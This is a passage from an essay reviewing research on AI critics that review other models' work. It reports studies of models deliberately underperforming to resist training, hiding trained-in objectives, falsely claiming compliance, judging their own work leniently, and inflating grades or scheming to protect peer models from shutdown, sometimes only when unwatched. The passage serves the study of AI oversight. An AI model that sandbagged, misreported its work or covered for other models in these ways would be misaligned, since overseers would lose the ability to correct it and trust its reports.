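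Good examples may also become harder to write. *An empirical study of methods for SFTing opaque reasoning*, an essay on LessWrong, notes that future models might reason in idiosyncratic English or without words, and that people then couldn't write reasoning for them to imitate. The essay sets up an experiment in which a model deliberately does badly on olympiad mathematics but performs normally on everything else. The training data comes only from those other tasks, and a much weaker model labels it. Developers of critics would face the same difficulty if they had good examples only for the flaws the critic was already willing to report.

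### Exploration hacking

A judge may be able to recognise a good critique of a difficult program even if nobody can write one. Developers can then use reinforcement learning, in which the critic writes its own critiques and the judge rewards the good ones. This method reinforces only what the critic tries, so a critic could defeat it through exploration hacking, which means deliberately avoiding the behaviour that training would reward.

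A common training method called GRPO illustrates the problem. The model makes several attempts at each task, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all the attempts receive the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from the reward. Suppose a critic writes eight critiques of each of 10,000 flawed programs. If 1% of its critiques report the flaw, about 770 of the groups will contain at least one report for training to reinforce, but if only one critique in 10,000 reports it, about eight groups will.

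*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition with two conditions. On a non-negligible share of the training tasks, the model must almost never produce the behaviour that developers want, and it must be capable of that behaviour. Evidence of the capability could be that the behaviour appears after someone rewords the task or slightly changes the model's weights. The paper's informal definition includes intent, but neither formal condition does, so a critic that had merely learned a persistent habit of omitting flaws could satisfy both.

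To see whether a model could resist training in this way, the team fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model to write faulty code when a task contained a sign of a safety evaluation. It passed about 65% of test cases on ordinary tasks and about 20% on the marked ones. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward good code on both. Lightly fine-tuned models recovered much of their ability, but heavily fine-tuned ones stayed at the low level on marked tasks while still performing well on ordinary ones. A model that was only instructed to underperform was much less resistant. On another coding benchmark, it returned to normal within 100 training steps, whereas a fine-tuned model kept underperforming for more than 500.

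Fine-tuning on demonstrations undid the resistance, even when the demonstrations came from a weaker model. Jang and colleagues collected code from a model with 4 billion parameters and kept the high-quality examples. After about 100 steps of fine-tuning on them, the resistant model's performance on marked tasks returned to normal. This is encouraging for training a strong critic on a weak critic's best work. But someone has to confirm that a critique describes a real flaw, whereas automatic tests can identify good code. The researchers had also installed the resistance by narrow fine-tuning, which they expected to be fairly easy to reverse.

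Models found it harder to resist training on tasks with several test cases than on multiple-choice questions, because their poor attempts still passed different numbers of tests, which gave training something to reinforce. A judge could likewise give critics partial credit, for example for naming the right function without explaining what is wrong with it. A separate model that read only the outputs could also reliably tell the resistant models from models that were simply less capable.

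Redwood Research's *Misalignment and Strategic Underperformance* explains why this matters for oversight. Developers would probably want to train AI reviewers they don't trust to perform well, and methods that rely on AI help might fail if the AI systems deliberately do badly. The safety case built on debate has the same weakness.

Jang and colleagues found little sign that existing models would engage in exploration hacking without encouragement. They told frontier models that they were in training and that showing dangerous capabilities would lead to shutdown or retraining. With no further prompting, most models answered honestly, refused or gave wrong answers to avoid spreading harmful information. Exploration hacking was rare, but it became more common in some models as the prompt supplied more of the strategy. When 12 models had to learn about the situation from files, the rate was 17.9%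 with the least information and 23.3% with the most. Many models reasoned about the training but didn't act on that reasoning. These rates are a poor guide to what a critic would do today, because the scenarios gave the models an obvious motive to underperform and newer models have since replaced many of them.

### Training models to admit what they left out

A developer can also ask a critic, after it has written its review, whether it noticed anything that it didn't mention. How useful the answer is depends on how readily the model admits to leaving things out, and models vary widely in their willingness to admit things. *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) examined the final reports that AI agents wrote after breaking a rule. The six models with the highest rates of rule-breaking each admitted the violation in fewer than half of their judged runs, while the other six each admitted it in more than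 half. In 12 of 20 runs, Gemma 4 26B falsely reported that it had complied.

Agents vary just as much in whether they report others. In *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers* (2026), agents worked in teams with a peer that cheated. Claude models mentioned the cheating in 87% to 97% of their final reports, and the other models in 0% to 20%. Of the agents told to expect an auditor, 31.0% reported the peer, compared with 29.0% of the rest. These agents weren't acting as critics, but the results suggest that the choice of model can matter far more than a warning about an auditor.

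Several groups have tried to train models to be more open. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes a method from OpenAI in which the model gives its answer and then writes a separate confession. The reward for an honest confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task, because a model that lost its task reward by admitting a fault would learn not to admit faults. The paper's own method puts an honest persona in a small set of extra weights, which developers switch off while the main model works, so they can make the persona as suspicious as they like without affecting the main model's behaviour. OpenAI has also explored training agents to produce a visible signal whenever they misbehave.

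*Spilling the Beans* (Li et al., 2026) used much simpler training. The model answers a factual question, sees a wrong answer attributed to it, and learns to admit that the answer was wrong. The researchers then gave models a hidden harmful objective and questioned them about it. They detected the objective in the trained models with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 means catching every case with no false alarms. The score was 0 for models without this training, because they lied. The trained models also revealed 28% to 100% of the objective's details, while the others revealed none.

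Models trained to admit factual mistakes also admitted hidden aims, but they had received those aims as instructions, so they had a clear statement to repeat. A critic's reason for withholding flaws might be harder to put into words. Rewarding confessions is also difficult when only the critic knows about a flaw, because a judge who can't find the flaw can't tell an honest "nothing to add" from a false one and would reward both. Confession training, like elicitation, therefore depends on models generalising from faults that developers can check to faults they can't.

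Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, question a copy of a model instead of the model itself. They took 14 models that other researchers had trained to have a secret trait, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and to deny it. For each model, they trained a student to imitate its answers to ordinary chat questions, then asked the student about itself. The table gives the average share of answers that admitted the trait, under three prompts that encouraged openness to different degrees.

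| Prompt | Original models | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral description of the model | 4% | 16% |
| Request for honesty | 7% | 40% |
| Direct question about a hidden goal | 22% | 65% |

The figures for each student are from the point in training when it confessed most. For some traits, confessions rose and then fell, perhaps because the student learned the trait first and the habit of hiding it later. Removing every training example that openly displayed the trait made no significant difference, so the students seem to have picked it up from patterns that people wouldn't notice. Students of a model with no secret trait rarely confessed to one, but when asked directly, they sometimes claimed two of the traits, as the model already did before this training.

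Developers could do the same with a critic, by training a student on its reviews and asking the student whether it leaves things out. The method worked much less well when the student came from a different base model, and when the original model seemed to have little awareness of its own trait. It also hasn't been tested on a model that plans to evade an audit, because Prasanna and colleagues know of no test model that does so reliably. The students admitted to general tendencies, so a developer who learned that a critic withholds security flaws would still have to find the ones it had already left unreported.

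## Whether critics that share a generator's weights cover for it

A critic that reports flaws in other models' work may still fail to report flaws in its own, and developers often have models review their own work. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, describe coding agents that write code and then review their own pull requests, and assistants that decide whether the actions they propose are safe. OpenAI's code generator and reviewer are another example. Such a critic may share the generator's mistakes as well as its knowledge, or have some reason to excuse those mistakes.

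Suppose a model writes a function for resetting passwords, and the reset links it sends out never expire. A copy of the model reviews the code and approves it. There are at least four possible explanations:

- The copies share a blind spot. Neither recognises that a reset link should expire.
- The reviewer prefers its own text. It finds the style of the code familiar and gives it too much credit.
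- The reviewer is lenient toward its own earlier action. It would object if a user pasted in the same code, but accepts it when the code appears in the conversation as its own work.
- The reviewer covers for the generator deliberately. It recognises the flaw and approves the code anyway, perhaps because a bad review would lead the company to shut the generator down.

The judge sees the same approval in every case, but the remedies are different.

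| Why the critic passes the flaw | Remedy | How the remedy can fall short |
|---|---|---|
| Shared blind spot | A different model | Other models make many of the same mistakes |
| Preference for its own text | Hidden authorship | The critic may still respond to the style |
| Leniency toward its own earlier action | A fresh context | The critic still misses flaws it can't recognise |
| Deliberate covering | Changed incentives or training | The critic may have other reasons to cover, and training may not reach every case |

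Deliberately covering for the generator is the only clear case of collusion. Leniency comes close, since the critic can recognise the flaw in other circumstances, but leniency doesn't require an intention to hide the flaw.

### Shared blind spots

Two equally accurate models can make quite different mistakes, and each can then catch many of the other's. To find out how often this happens, it isn't enough to count how often the models agree, because two accurate models will agree on most questions simply by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, therefore compare the agreement they observe with the agreement they would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy:

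similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A score of 0 means that the models agree no more than independent models would, and higher scores mean that their mistakes overlap more.

For example, suppose two models each answer 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and every question has four options. If the models were independent, both would be right on 64% of questions. Both would be wrong on 4%, and they would pick the same one of the three wrong options in a third of those cases, or about 1.3% of all questions. The expected agreement is therefore about 65.3%. Here are two invented pairs of models with this accuracy:

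| Out of 100 questions | Pair A | Pair B |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 70 | 70 |
| One right, one wrong | 20 | 20 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 8 | 2 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 2 | 8 |
| Observed agreement | 78% | 72% |
| Similarity | 0.37 | 0.19 |

An older measure that records only whether each answer is right or wrong would give both pairs the same score, although they differ greatly for oversight. Suppose one model in each pair is the generator and the other is a critic that objects whenever its own answer differs. The generator makes 20 mistakes. In pair A, the critic gives the same wrong answer on eight of them and so passes 40%, while in pair B it passes 10%. An independent critic of the same accuracy would pass about 7%.

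Goel and colleagues' full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, so a shared wrong answer counts for more when both models are confident in it than when both barely favour it.

Goel and colleagues applied it to 130 models on two sets of multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty doesn't seem to explain the trend. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, but they treat the cause as an open question.

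Better generators make fewer errors, but critics may catch a smaller share of them. This is a problem for the hope that critics will keep pace with generators, though it doesn't mean that more flaws will get through. If a generator is wrong 20% of the time and the critic passes a tenth of its mistakes, 2% of all answers are wrong and unflagged. If a better generator is wrong 10% of the time and a critic more like it passes a fifth of its mistakes, the result is still 2%.

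*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern with a simpler measure: how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and four options per question, this happened about 60% of the time, compared with one-third if they had picked wrong answers at random. On another, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, it happened 42% of the time, compared with about 13% at random.

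Models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The increase was 2.2 percentage points on the smaller leaderboard and 6.6 points on the larger one. Accuracy had a much larger effect on the smaller leaderboard, where the fitted coefficients imply that two models each one standard deviation more accurate than average would agree on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average models. On the larger leaderboard, the difference was about 5 points. So a developer who replaces a critic that is a copy of the generator with an equally accurate model from another company should expect to catch some new mistakes, but perhaps fewer than they hoped.

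Both studies may exaggerate the problem somewhat. Benchmark answer keys can contain mistakes, and if two models both give the true answer to such a question, the benchmark marks both wrong and they appear to share an error. These mistakes would make up a larger share of the apparent errors of better models. Multiple-choice questions are also an imperfect guide to how well critics work. A model that doesn't know a fact has little to go on when it checks another model's answer, whereas a critic reading a program can trace what the program does or run it.

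Models from different developers can still make very similar mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. A developer who wants a critic with different blind spots should therefore measure how often its wrong answers match the generator's on questions with known answers.

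### When shared mistakes look like favouritism

A critic can seem biased toward related models because it makes the same mistakes they do. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for grading other models. The grades were too high for models less accurate than the grader, especially those from the same company. The grader could not have favoured any model, because the researchers only compared its answers with the other models' answers. A wrong answer counted as correct whenever the grader had chosen it too.

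Goel and colleagues had nine models judge whether written answers from 39 models were correct, relying on the judges' own knowledge. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a much smaller Qwen model, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model answered 51% correctly and the smaller Qwen model 41%.

All nine judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The researchers call this affinity bias, after interviewers' tendency to favour candidates like themselves. But a judge that relies on its own knowledge will accept a wrong answer if it makes the same mistake, so shared mistakes could produce much of the same pattern without any bias toward similar models. The researchers acknowledge that they haven't shown that similarity causes the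 higher scores.

A critic that makes different mistakes than the generator can be useful even if it is weaker. Goel and colleagues trained strong models on labels from weaker ones, across 12 model pairs and 15 tasks. The strong models tended to improve more when their initial mistakes were less like the weaker model's. This gives developers a reason beyond presumed honesty to consider a weaker trusted critic, which may know a few things that a copy of the generator doesn't.

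### Preference for one's own text

Some models seem to favour their own writing. In earlier research reviewed by Khullar and colleagues, one group found that GPT-4 could recognise its own text, and that this ability was connected with a preference for it. Another group traced the preference to familiarity, because models give higher scores to text that is more predictable to them, as their own text is. If familiarity is the cause, a critic can favour its own work without recognising it. A third group found that the preference extends to text by other models in the same family.

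More capable models still favor their own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on work from the research group Epoch AI, and the models preferred their own output to better human work.

That result is worrying for anyone who wants a model to choose between its own work and someone else's, but it doesn't establish why the models chose badly. A model would make the same choice if it couldn't recognize what makes the human work better, or if it had written its own work in the way it considered best. Even a strong preference for its own answers isn't always a bias, since a model whose answers are better in 70% of comparisons should choose them 70% of the time. To measure the bias, testers need an independent assessment of quality, as Epoch AI had from its own staff.

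Hiding the author's name is an easy precaution, but a critic can still respond to the author's style. Developers could have another model rewrite the work before the critic reads it, although this might remove a flaw or introduce one. Code is easier to disguise because ordinary software can rename variables and change the layout without affecting what the program does.

This preference probably does less harm when a critic only lists the flaws in one piece of work than when it ranks several. But rewards in training often depend on such comparisons. If a critic ranks its own style too highly, training would push the generator further toward that style and make any flaws that tend to come with it more common.

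### Leniency toward one's own earlier action

A critic can also change its assessment of exactly the same work depending on where the work appears in the conversation. Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In one experiment, a model wrote a patch for a real software problem and rated its correctness on a ten-point scale, and the project's own tests established whether the patch worked. The researchers compared three arrangements:

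- In a fresh context, a user presented the patch as a proposed solution, and the model rated it.
- In a single response, the model wrote the patch and then rated it.
- In a later turn, the user asked the model to rate the patch that appeared as its previous reply.

They summarised the ratings with AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. A critic that guesses at random scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For example, if two working patches are rated 9 and 7 and two faulty ones 5 and 3, every working patch is rated above every faulty one, so the AUROC is 1. If the critic raises the 5 to an 8, that faulty patch is rated above the working patch with a 7. Only three of the four comparisons are then right, and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

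The model's AUROC was 0.99 when it rated the patch in a fresh context, 0.92 in a later turn, and 0.89 in the same response. This means it put about 1 in 100 pairs in the wrong order in a fresh context, but 8 to 11 in 100 when it rated the patch as its own work.

Khullar and colleagues found that when a critic rated its own patches, ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones. No change to the pass mark can fully correct for this, because the ratings distinguish faulty patches from working ones less well. If the critic were equally generous to all its patches, the AUROC wouldn't fall, and developers could correct for the generosity by requiring a higher rating.

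Models also tended to judge the safety of their own actions more leniently. The researchers planted comments in code repositories that encouraged unsafe programming, kept the patches in which the model had followed them, and asked the model whether to approve each patch. In one setting, the model was five times as likely to approve such a patch when it appeared as its own work. In a separate email test, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh context, but at 0 when it had disclosed the document itself. Shifts toward greater severity were five to ten times rarer. Giving a model more room to reason didn't consistently help.

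Telling the critic who wrote the work makes little difference. In a fresh context, attributing an insecure patch to the critic itself, to another model or to nobody typically changed the average risk rating by no more than half a point out of ten. The work's position in the conversation also wasn't enough by itself to make the critic lenient. When the researchers inserted another model's patch as though the critic had written it, the AUROC stayed at 0.99. The critic was most lenient when it had written the work and the conversation also presented the work as its own.

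A critic could do very well on a test and still be too lenient on its own code in daily use, because testers often use a fixed collection of examples that other models or people wrote. Tests with planted flaws have the same weakness if another model or a person inserts the flaws.

At least for the tasks in this experiment, developers can fix the problem by copying the work into a new conversation and asking for a review there. This takes more computation than a follow-up question, because the model has to process the material again, but it doesn't require another model or more training. In the patch experiment, the critic in the fresh context had the same weights as the generator and still told working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly. So a critic that shares the generator's weights doesn't necessarily miss the generator's mistakes, although the tests that decided which patches worked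 could have missed some flaws too.

Khullar and colleagues used short, simple tasks, and they don't know how large the effect would be in long sessions where an agent takes hundreds of steps. A fresh context could also be harder to arrange in such sessions, because a critic may need much of the agent's history to understand its work. If that history includes the agent's justifications for each step, they may persuade the critic even in a new conversation.

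Most of these models are very unlikely to have been scheming, yet they went easy on their own mistakes. A critic that reports everyone else's flaws but passes its own may therefore have no plan to collude or protect itself. Even if a developer could prove that a critic had no such plan, they would still need to check it for leniency.

### Deliberate covering

*Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026), from a team led by Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, gives clearer evidence of deliberate covering. The team placed eight models in situations where doing their job properly would lead to another model's shutdown. All eight sometimes protected the other model in some way. The grading tasks are the most relevant here, because the model acted as a critic and could protect its peer by giving it a better report.

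The team's follow-up, *Frontier models resist the shutdown of other models* (2026), describes two such tasks, both at a fictional company. In one, an agent summarises another AI agent's financial results for the year and grades that agent from A to C. The results show steady losses, so an honest grade is a C, and company policy is to shut down any agent with that grade. In the other, the agent marks 20 of its peer's answers. The peer will be shut down if its average score falls below a threshold, such as 80%. Its answers aren't good enough to reach that threshold.

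The agent receives no instruction to protect its peer, but it does read a record of 47 earlier games between them. The record ends with a trust score of 9.5 out of 10 for a cooperative peer, 5.2 for a mixed one and 2.1 for an uncooperative one.

An agent might give too high a mark by mistake, so the team also ran the tasks without mentioning a shutdown policy. It measured the difference:

share of inflated scores with the shutdown policy − share of inflated scores without it.

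If an agent passed its peer in 30% of runs with the policy and 10% without it, for example, the result would be 20 percentage points. Shared blind spots and a preference for familiar text should affect both versions about equally, so the difference measures how the agent responds to the consequences of an honest score.

The models' written reasoning provides more direct evidence of intent. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Gemini 3 Pro invented elaborate technical justifications for marking wrong answers as correct, and reasoned that this would lift its peer above the threshold. Gemini 3 Flash weighed scoring accurately against protecting its partner. This reasoning points to collusion rather than a shared blind spot. Some models also marked accurately when they believed people were watching but inflated scores otherwise.

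Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused to complete tasks that would lead to a peer's shutdown, called them unethical and argued that the peer deserved an appeal. Such refusals are inconvenient for the company, but they aren't collusion, because the person who asked for the report knows they haven't received one.

Other researchers repeated the core experiments later in 2026 with five of the eight models. The effect went in the same direction in all five, and it generally grew with the trust score. Its size is less certain, because the replication used only 50 runs for each combination of model, task and peer, and its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original rates by more than 20 percentage points. Google's changes to the model in the meantime may partly explain that difference.

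The scenarios may encourage models to act out a story about loyal machines. Google DeepMind researchers had found that models' efforts to avoid their own shutdown nearly disappeared once prompts stopped stressing the importance of the assigned goal. Song told Kahn that her team's prompts contained no such language. Still, few companies give reviewers a trust score for the agent under review or tell them that a low mark will permanently shut it down. The team doesn't know why the models behave this way. The models might be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data, applying an overly broad idea of harm, or acting on a real preference for keeping other models running.

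Shared weights are also a doubtful explanation. The standard version of the tasks names both agents after the same model family, such as "Gemini Agent 1" and "Gemini Agent 2", which might suggest loyalty between copies. The researchers who repeated the experiments also replaced the AI peer with a human employee who would be fired after a low score. They found no significant difference between the protection given to AI peers and to people in the four models they tested, though their samples were small and could have missed a modest difference. Even so, the result fits a general reluctance to harm a colleague better than a special bond between AI systems.

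If so, using a different model as the critic won't necessarily prevent this kind of covering, because that model may be just as reluctant to report flaws. Changing what the critic is told about the consequences of its report would make more sense. In the earlier payoff example, the critic reported a flaw because the expected reward of 8 exceeded *c*, the value of covering for the generator, which was 4. If learning that its report will shut the generator down raises *c* to 9, the critic stays silent. Developers can keep *c* lower by separating the review from the decision about the generator's future, and by leaving any history between the two models out of the critic's prompt.

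A capable critic may work out the consequences anyway. When its verdicts serve as rewards in training, every serious criticism changes the generator's weights, and some critics might regard that as harm to the generator. The grading tasks don't test this case. They involve a permanent shutdown, a much more dramatic consequence than a correction or a lower reward, so a critic would probably cover for a generator less often in ordinary code review than in these tasks.

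Training a critic to stop deliberately covering for a generator may also only partly work. In *Model Organisms of Collusion*, Rivera, Spiesberger and colleagues (2026) retrained deliberately collusive reviewers on one discovered failure. The reviewers' other failures became much less common but didn't disappear.

### Finding out why a critic passed a flaw

Developers can narrow down the explanation by changing one condition at a time. They would need real flaws from the generator's own work, such as bugs that users found after release, since a critic may not be lenient toward flaws that somebody else planted. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they collect 100 of these and have a copy of the generator review the code under several conditions:

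| Conditions of the review | Flaws the critic doesn't report |
|---|---|
| Same conversation in which the model wrote the code | 50 |
| Fresh context | 35 |
| Fresh context, code rewritten in another style | 31 |
| As above, with no mention that a bad review would shut down the generator | 25 |

With a fresh context, the critic reports 15 more flaws, which suggests leniency. It reports another four when the developers change the style and six more when they remove the threat of shutdown, although differences this small could be due to chance and might change if the developers applied the steps in another order. The developers could then give the 25 remaining cases to a different model. If it reports 12 of them, those seem to be blind spots of the original critic, and both models may share the other 13.

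But a critic that was deliberately hiding flaws for some other reason could produce the same 25 silences. If it wanted to preserve a certain kind of backdoor, for example, it could pass that backdoor regardless of who had written the code, how the code looked or what would happen to the author. The different model might expose the backdoor without revealing why the original critic had passed it. Developers would then have to use training or questioning to find out whether the original critic had recognised it. They can reject the code in the meantime, because the original critic's reason for staying silent doesn't make the different model's report any harder to check.

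## Whether a judge can use criticism from a critic it cannot trust

A judge can use criticism from a critic it doesn't trust by checking the criticism itself. If a critic says that a program fails on a certain input, the judge can trace the program on that input, and the critic's motives don't affect the result. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) applies this idea to ranking models. The judges decide only whether a specific, falsifiable claim about an answer is true, so they can judge it even when they can't understand the whole answer. But this only works if the judge actually checks the claim and the critic raises the flaws that matter.

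### When a critic helps a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied five pairs of models. The stronger model in each pair wrote an answer and argued for it, and the weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers then added a critic, a copy of the stronger model, which decided for itself whether to agree with the answer and gave its reasons. The judge could see the whole task, so the critic had no private information. Three pairs worked on 976 competitive programming problems. The other two worked on 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver infers a rule from example grids and applies it to a new one.

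They scored the judges by macro-F1, because a judge that approves nearly everything can look accurate when most answers are right. For one kind of verdict,

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses),

and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "correct" and the F1 for "incorrect". Suppose that 80 of 100 answers are correct. A judge that accepts all 100 is right 80% of the time, but its macro-F1 is only 44%, since it scores 89% on correct answers and zero on incorrect ones. A judge that accepts 72 of the correct answers and rejects 14 of the incorrect ones is right 86% of the time and has a macro-F1 of 79%.

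The last two columns of the table show how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict.

| Stronger model / judge | Task | Gain from critic, in points of macro-F1 | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 | 99% | 98% |
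| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The changes in the bottom two rows could be due to chance. The 14-point gain for the larger Qwen pair somewhat overstates how much the critic helped, because the judge's instructions made it perform badly without a critic. With simpler instructions, the gain was 7.3 points.

Where the critic helped, it mainly stopped the judge from accepting wrong answers. The Gemini judge, for example, wrongly accepted 8.3% of all answers, down from 18.3%, and none of the three judges rejected many more correct answers than before. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement. Removing the later exchanges left 94% to 99% of these judges' verdicts unchanged. Replies may help more in training, since *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* found that an extra rebuttal partly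 made up for a weaker judge.

### Checking an objection or taking it on trust

Two conditions separated the three successful pairs from the other two. First, the critic had to be better than the unaided judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. In the two unsuccessful pairs, the judge was already about as good as the critic. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the judge in the larger Qwen pair with one as strong as the critic, the gain shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. It wasn't enough for evaluation to be easier than generation, as Leike's principle has it, because that was true in all five pairs. The stronger models solved 60% to 74% of the tasks but judged 76% to 91% of answers correctly.

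The second condition was that the judge had to check the critic's objection instead of summarising it. The gpt-oss judge's rate of checking fell from 82% to 31% once a critic had spoken, as if the critic had already done the checking. These rates come from an AI reviewer whose labels no person verified, but small labelling errors could not explain so large a fall. The same two pairs failed both conditions, so the experiment can't show which mattered more, and five pairs are too few to establish a general rule.

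One programming problem shows how checking should work. The program receives two numbers, *n* and *s*, and must build a tree with *n* nodes whose subtree sizes add up to *s*, or report that no such tree exists. A node's subtree consists of the node and everything below it. The root's subtree always has size *n*, and each of the other *n* − 1 nodes has a subtree of at least 1, so the smallest possible sum is

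*n* + (*n* − 1) = 2*n* − 1.

The generator's program rejected a sum *s* as too small only if it was less than *n*, the number of nodes. Without a critic, the judge traced the program on the examples from the problem statement and one trivial case, found no error and accepted it. The critic objected that the true minimum was 2*n* − 1. The judge derived this minimum itself and tried *n* = 3 and *s* = 3. The smallest sum for three nodes is 3 + 1 + 1 = 5, so the request is impossible, but the program builds a tree anyway. The judge changed its verdict without having to solve the original problem.

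In another case, the gpt-oss critic correctly objected that a program failed when its input was zero, printing 4 instead of 1. The judge drew up a table of checks in which the program printed 1 because of a special rule for zero, but the program had no such rule. The judge then dismissed the objection with 99% confidence. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, their summary of the work, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal recommend that developers test for both conditions on a small set of labelled examples before relying on a critic.

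Telling the judge to be more suspicious does not reliably help. In one example, the generator and the critic both correctly said that a program was right. The judge, which had been told to write its own test and distrust the generator's defence, reported a bug that the preceding line of code made impossible.

### What checking cannot reveal

The critics in this experiment were instructed to help. A dishonest critic could raise false objections. A careful judge should catch many of them, but even honest critics can raise false objections that look convincing. One critic traced a correct program but forgot that the program updates a counter after each step. When the generator pointed this out, the critic repeated the same trace. To see the mistake, a judge would have had to trace the program itself instead of relying on the critic's account.

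Checking a critic's claims doesn't reveal flaws that the critic leaves out. The judges in the successful pairs seem to have offered little protection against such omissions, because their macro-F1 with a critic present was within three points of the critic's own. The Gemini critic and its judge each approved wrong answers in 8.3% of all cases. For Opus the figures were 20.2% for the critic and 18.5% for the judge, and for the larger Qwen pair they were 7.2% and 8.7%. These totals don't prove that the critic and judge approved the same wrong answers, but they suggest that the judge seldom caught those the critic had approved. A critic that began to approve flawed work on purpose could therefore probably get the judge to approve it too.

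A critic can also do harm by raising a true but minor complaint that draws the judge's attention away from a grave flaw. Let *r* be the share of serious flaws that the critic reports, *v* the chance that the judge confirms a reported flaw, and *u* the chance that the judge finds an unreported one without help. Then

chance of catching a serious flaw = *rv* + (1 − *r*)*u*.

Suppose that *v* is 90% and that the judge finds 40% of serious flaws when working alone. If the judge searches just as hard when a critic is present, *u* stays at 40%, and even a critic that reports nothing serious does no harm. If the judge spends its time on minor complaints and *u* drops to 20%, the critic has to report about 29% of serious flaws to make up for the distraction. A critic that reports fewer leaves the judge worse off than it would be with no critic, even if every complaint is true.

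Some evidence suggests that critics change where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 developers reviewed programs with or without a ChatGPT review to start from. Those who had one kept 89% of the issues it raised and tended to comment on the places it had named, while developers working alone varied much more in where they commented. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* cites this experiment, in which the AI reviews led developers to more minor issues but no additional serious ones, and didn't save them any time.

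A judge can't easily recognise such a critique by its content, because honest critics write similar ones. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025) examined more than 100 pairs of critiques and responses and found that AI critics often concentrated on surface details and missed critical errors. As a simple precaution, the judge could search the work and record a verdict before reading the critique. This takes longer, but it keeps the critic from steering the first search.

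### Confirmation bias

People who check an AI system's answer may also treat a failure to find evidence against it as evidence for it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, came to this problem through a hopeful result from 2022. Samuel Bowman and colleagues had found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone, which looked like evidence that people can get good answers out of an unreliable model by questioning it.

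Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On questions of factual knowledge, people did best when they didn't question the model at all. They sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the right answer and 5.6 when they got a wrong one. Harder questions may have led to longer conversations, but the pattern doesn't suggest that people succeeded by cross-examining the model. Recchia and colleagues think much of the success came from people answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's.

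A made-up example shows why this strategy looks better than it is. Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 of 100 questions and guesses the rest from four options, for an expected score of 55. The model answers 70% correctly, whether or not the person knows the answer. If the person answers the 40 questions they know and accepts the model's answers to the other 60, the expected score is 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82. That is higher than either would score alone, although the person never caught a mistake by the model on a question they couldn't already answer. Once the model knows everything the person knows, the advantage disappears. The strategy can't explain Bowman's results on a second task, which asked about long stories that participants had no time to read in full. On that task, the reanalysis found no link between conversation length and accuracy.

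In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation involving Lojban, a constructed language. Participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and knew that its answers were usually but not always right. Half also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check that answer. Everyone then spent about 20 minutes researching online without AI tools.

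The guidance didn't help. Participants who had it were right 73% of the time, and the others 74%. Both groups would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from GPT-4. Doing research also made both groups more confident in GPT-4's wrong answers, though their confidence rose more for its right answers. One participant found nothing that specifically disputed the AI's answer and concluded that it had to be correct.

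For the twelve questions that GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested research questions would help a non-expert find the right answer. GPT-4 wasn't trying to mislead anyone. A dishonest critic could do more harm by suggesting only checks that the work would pass, and a judge who carried them all out would become more confident in the work. However, Recchia and colleagues tested only simple kinds of help, and nobody in the main experiment received a critique that named a specific flaw. They say their results reveal little about stronger methods such as debate.

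### Experiments with deliberately misleading advice

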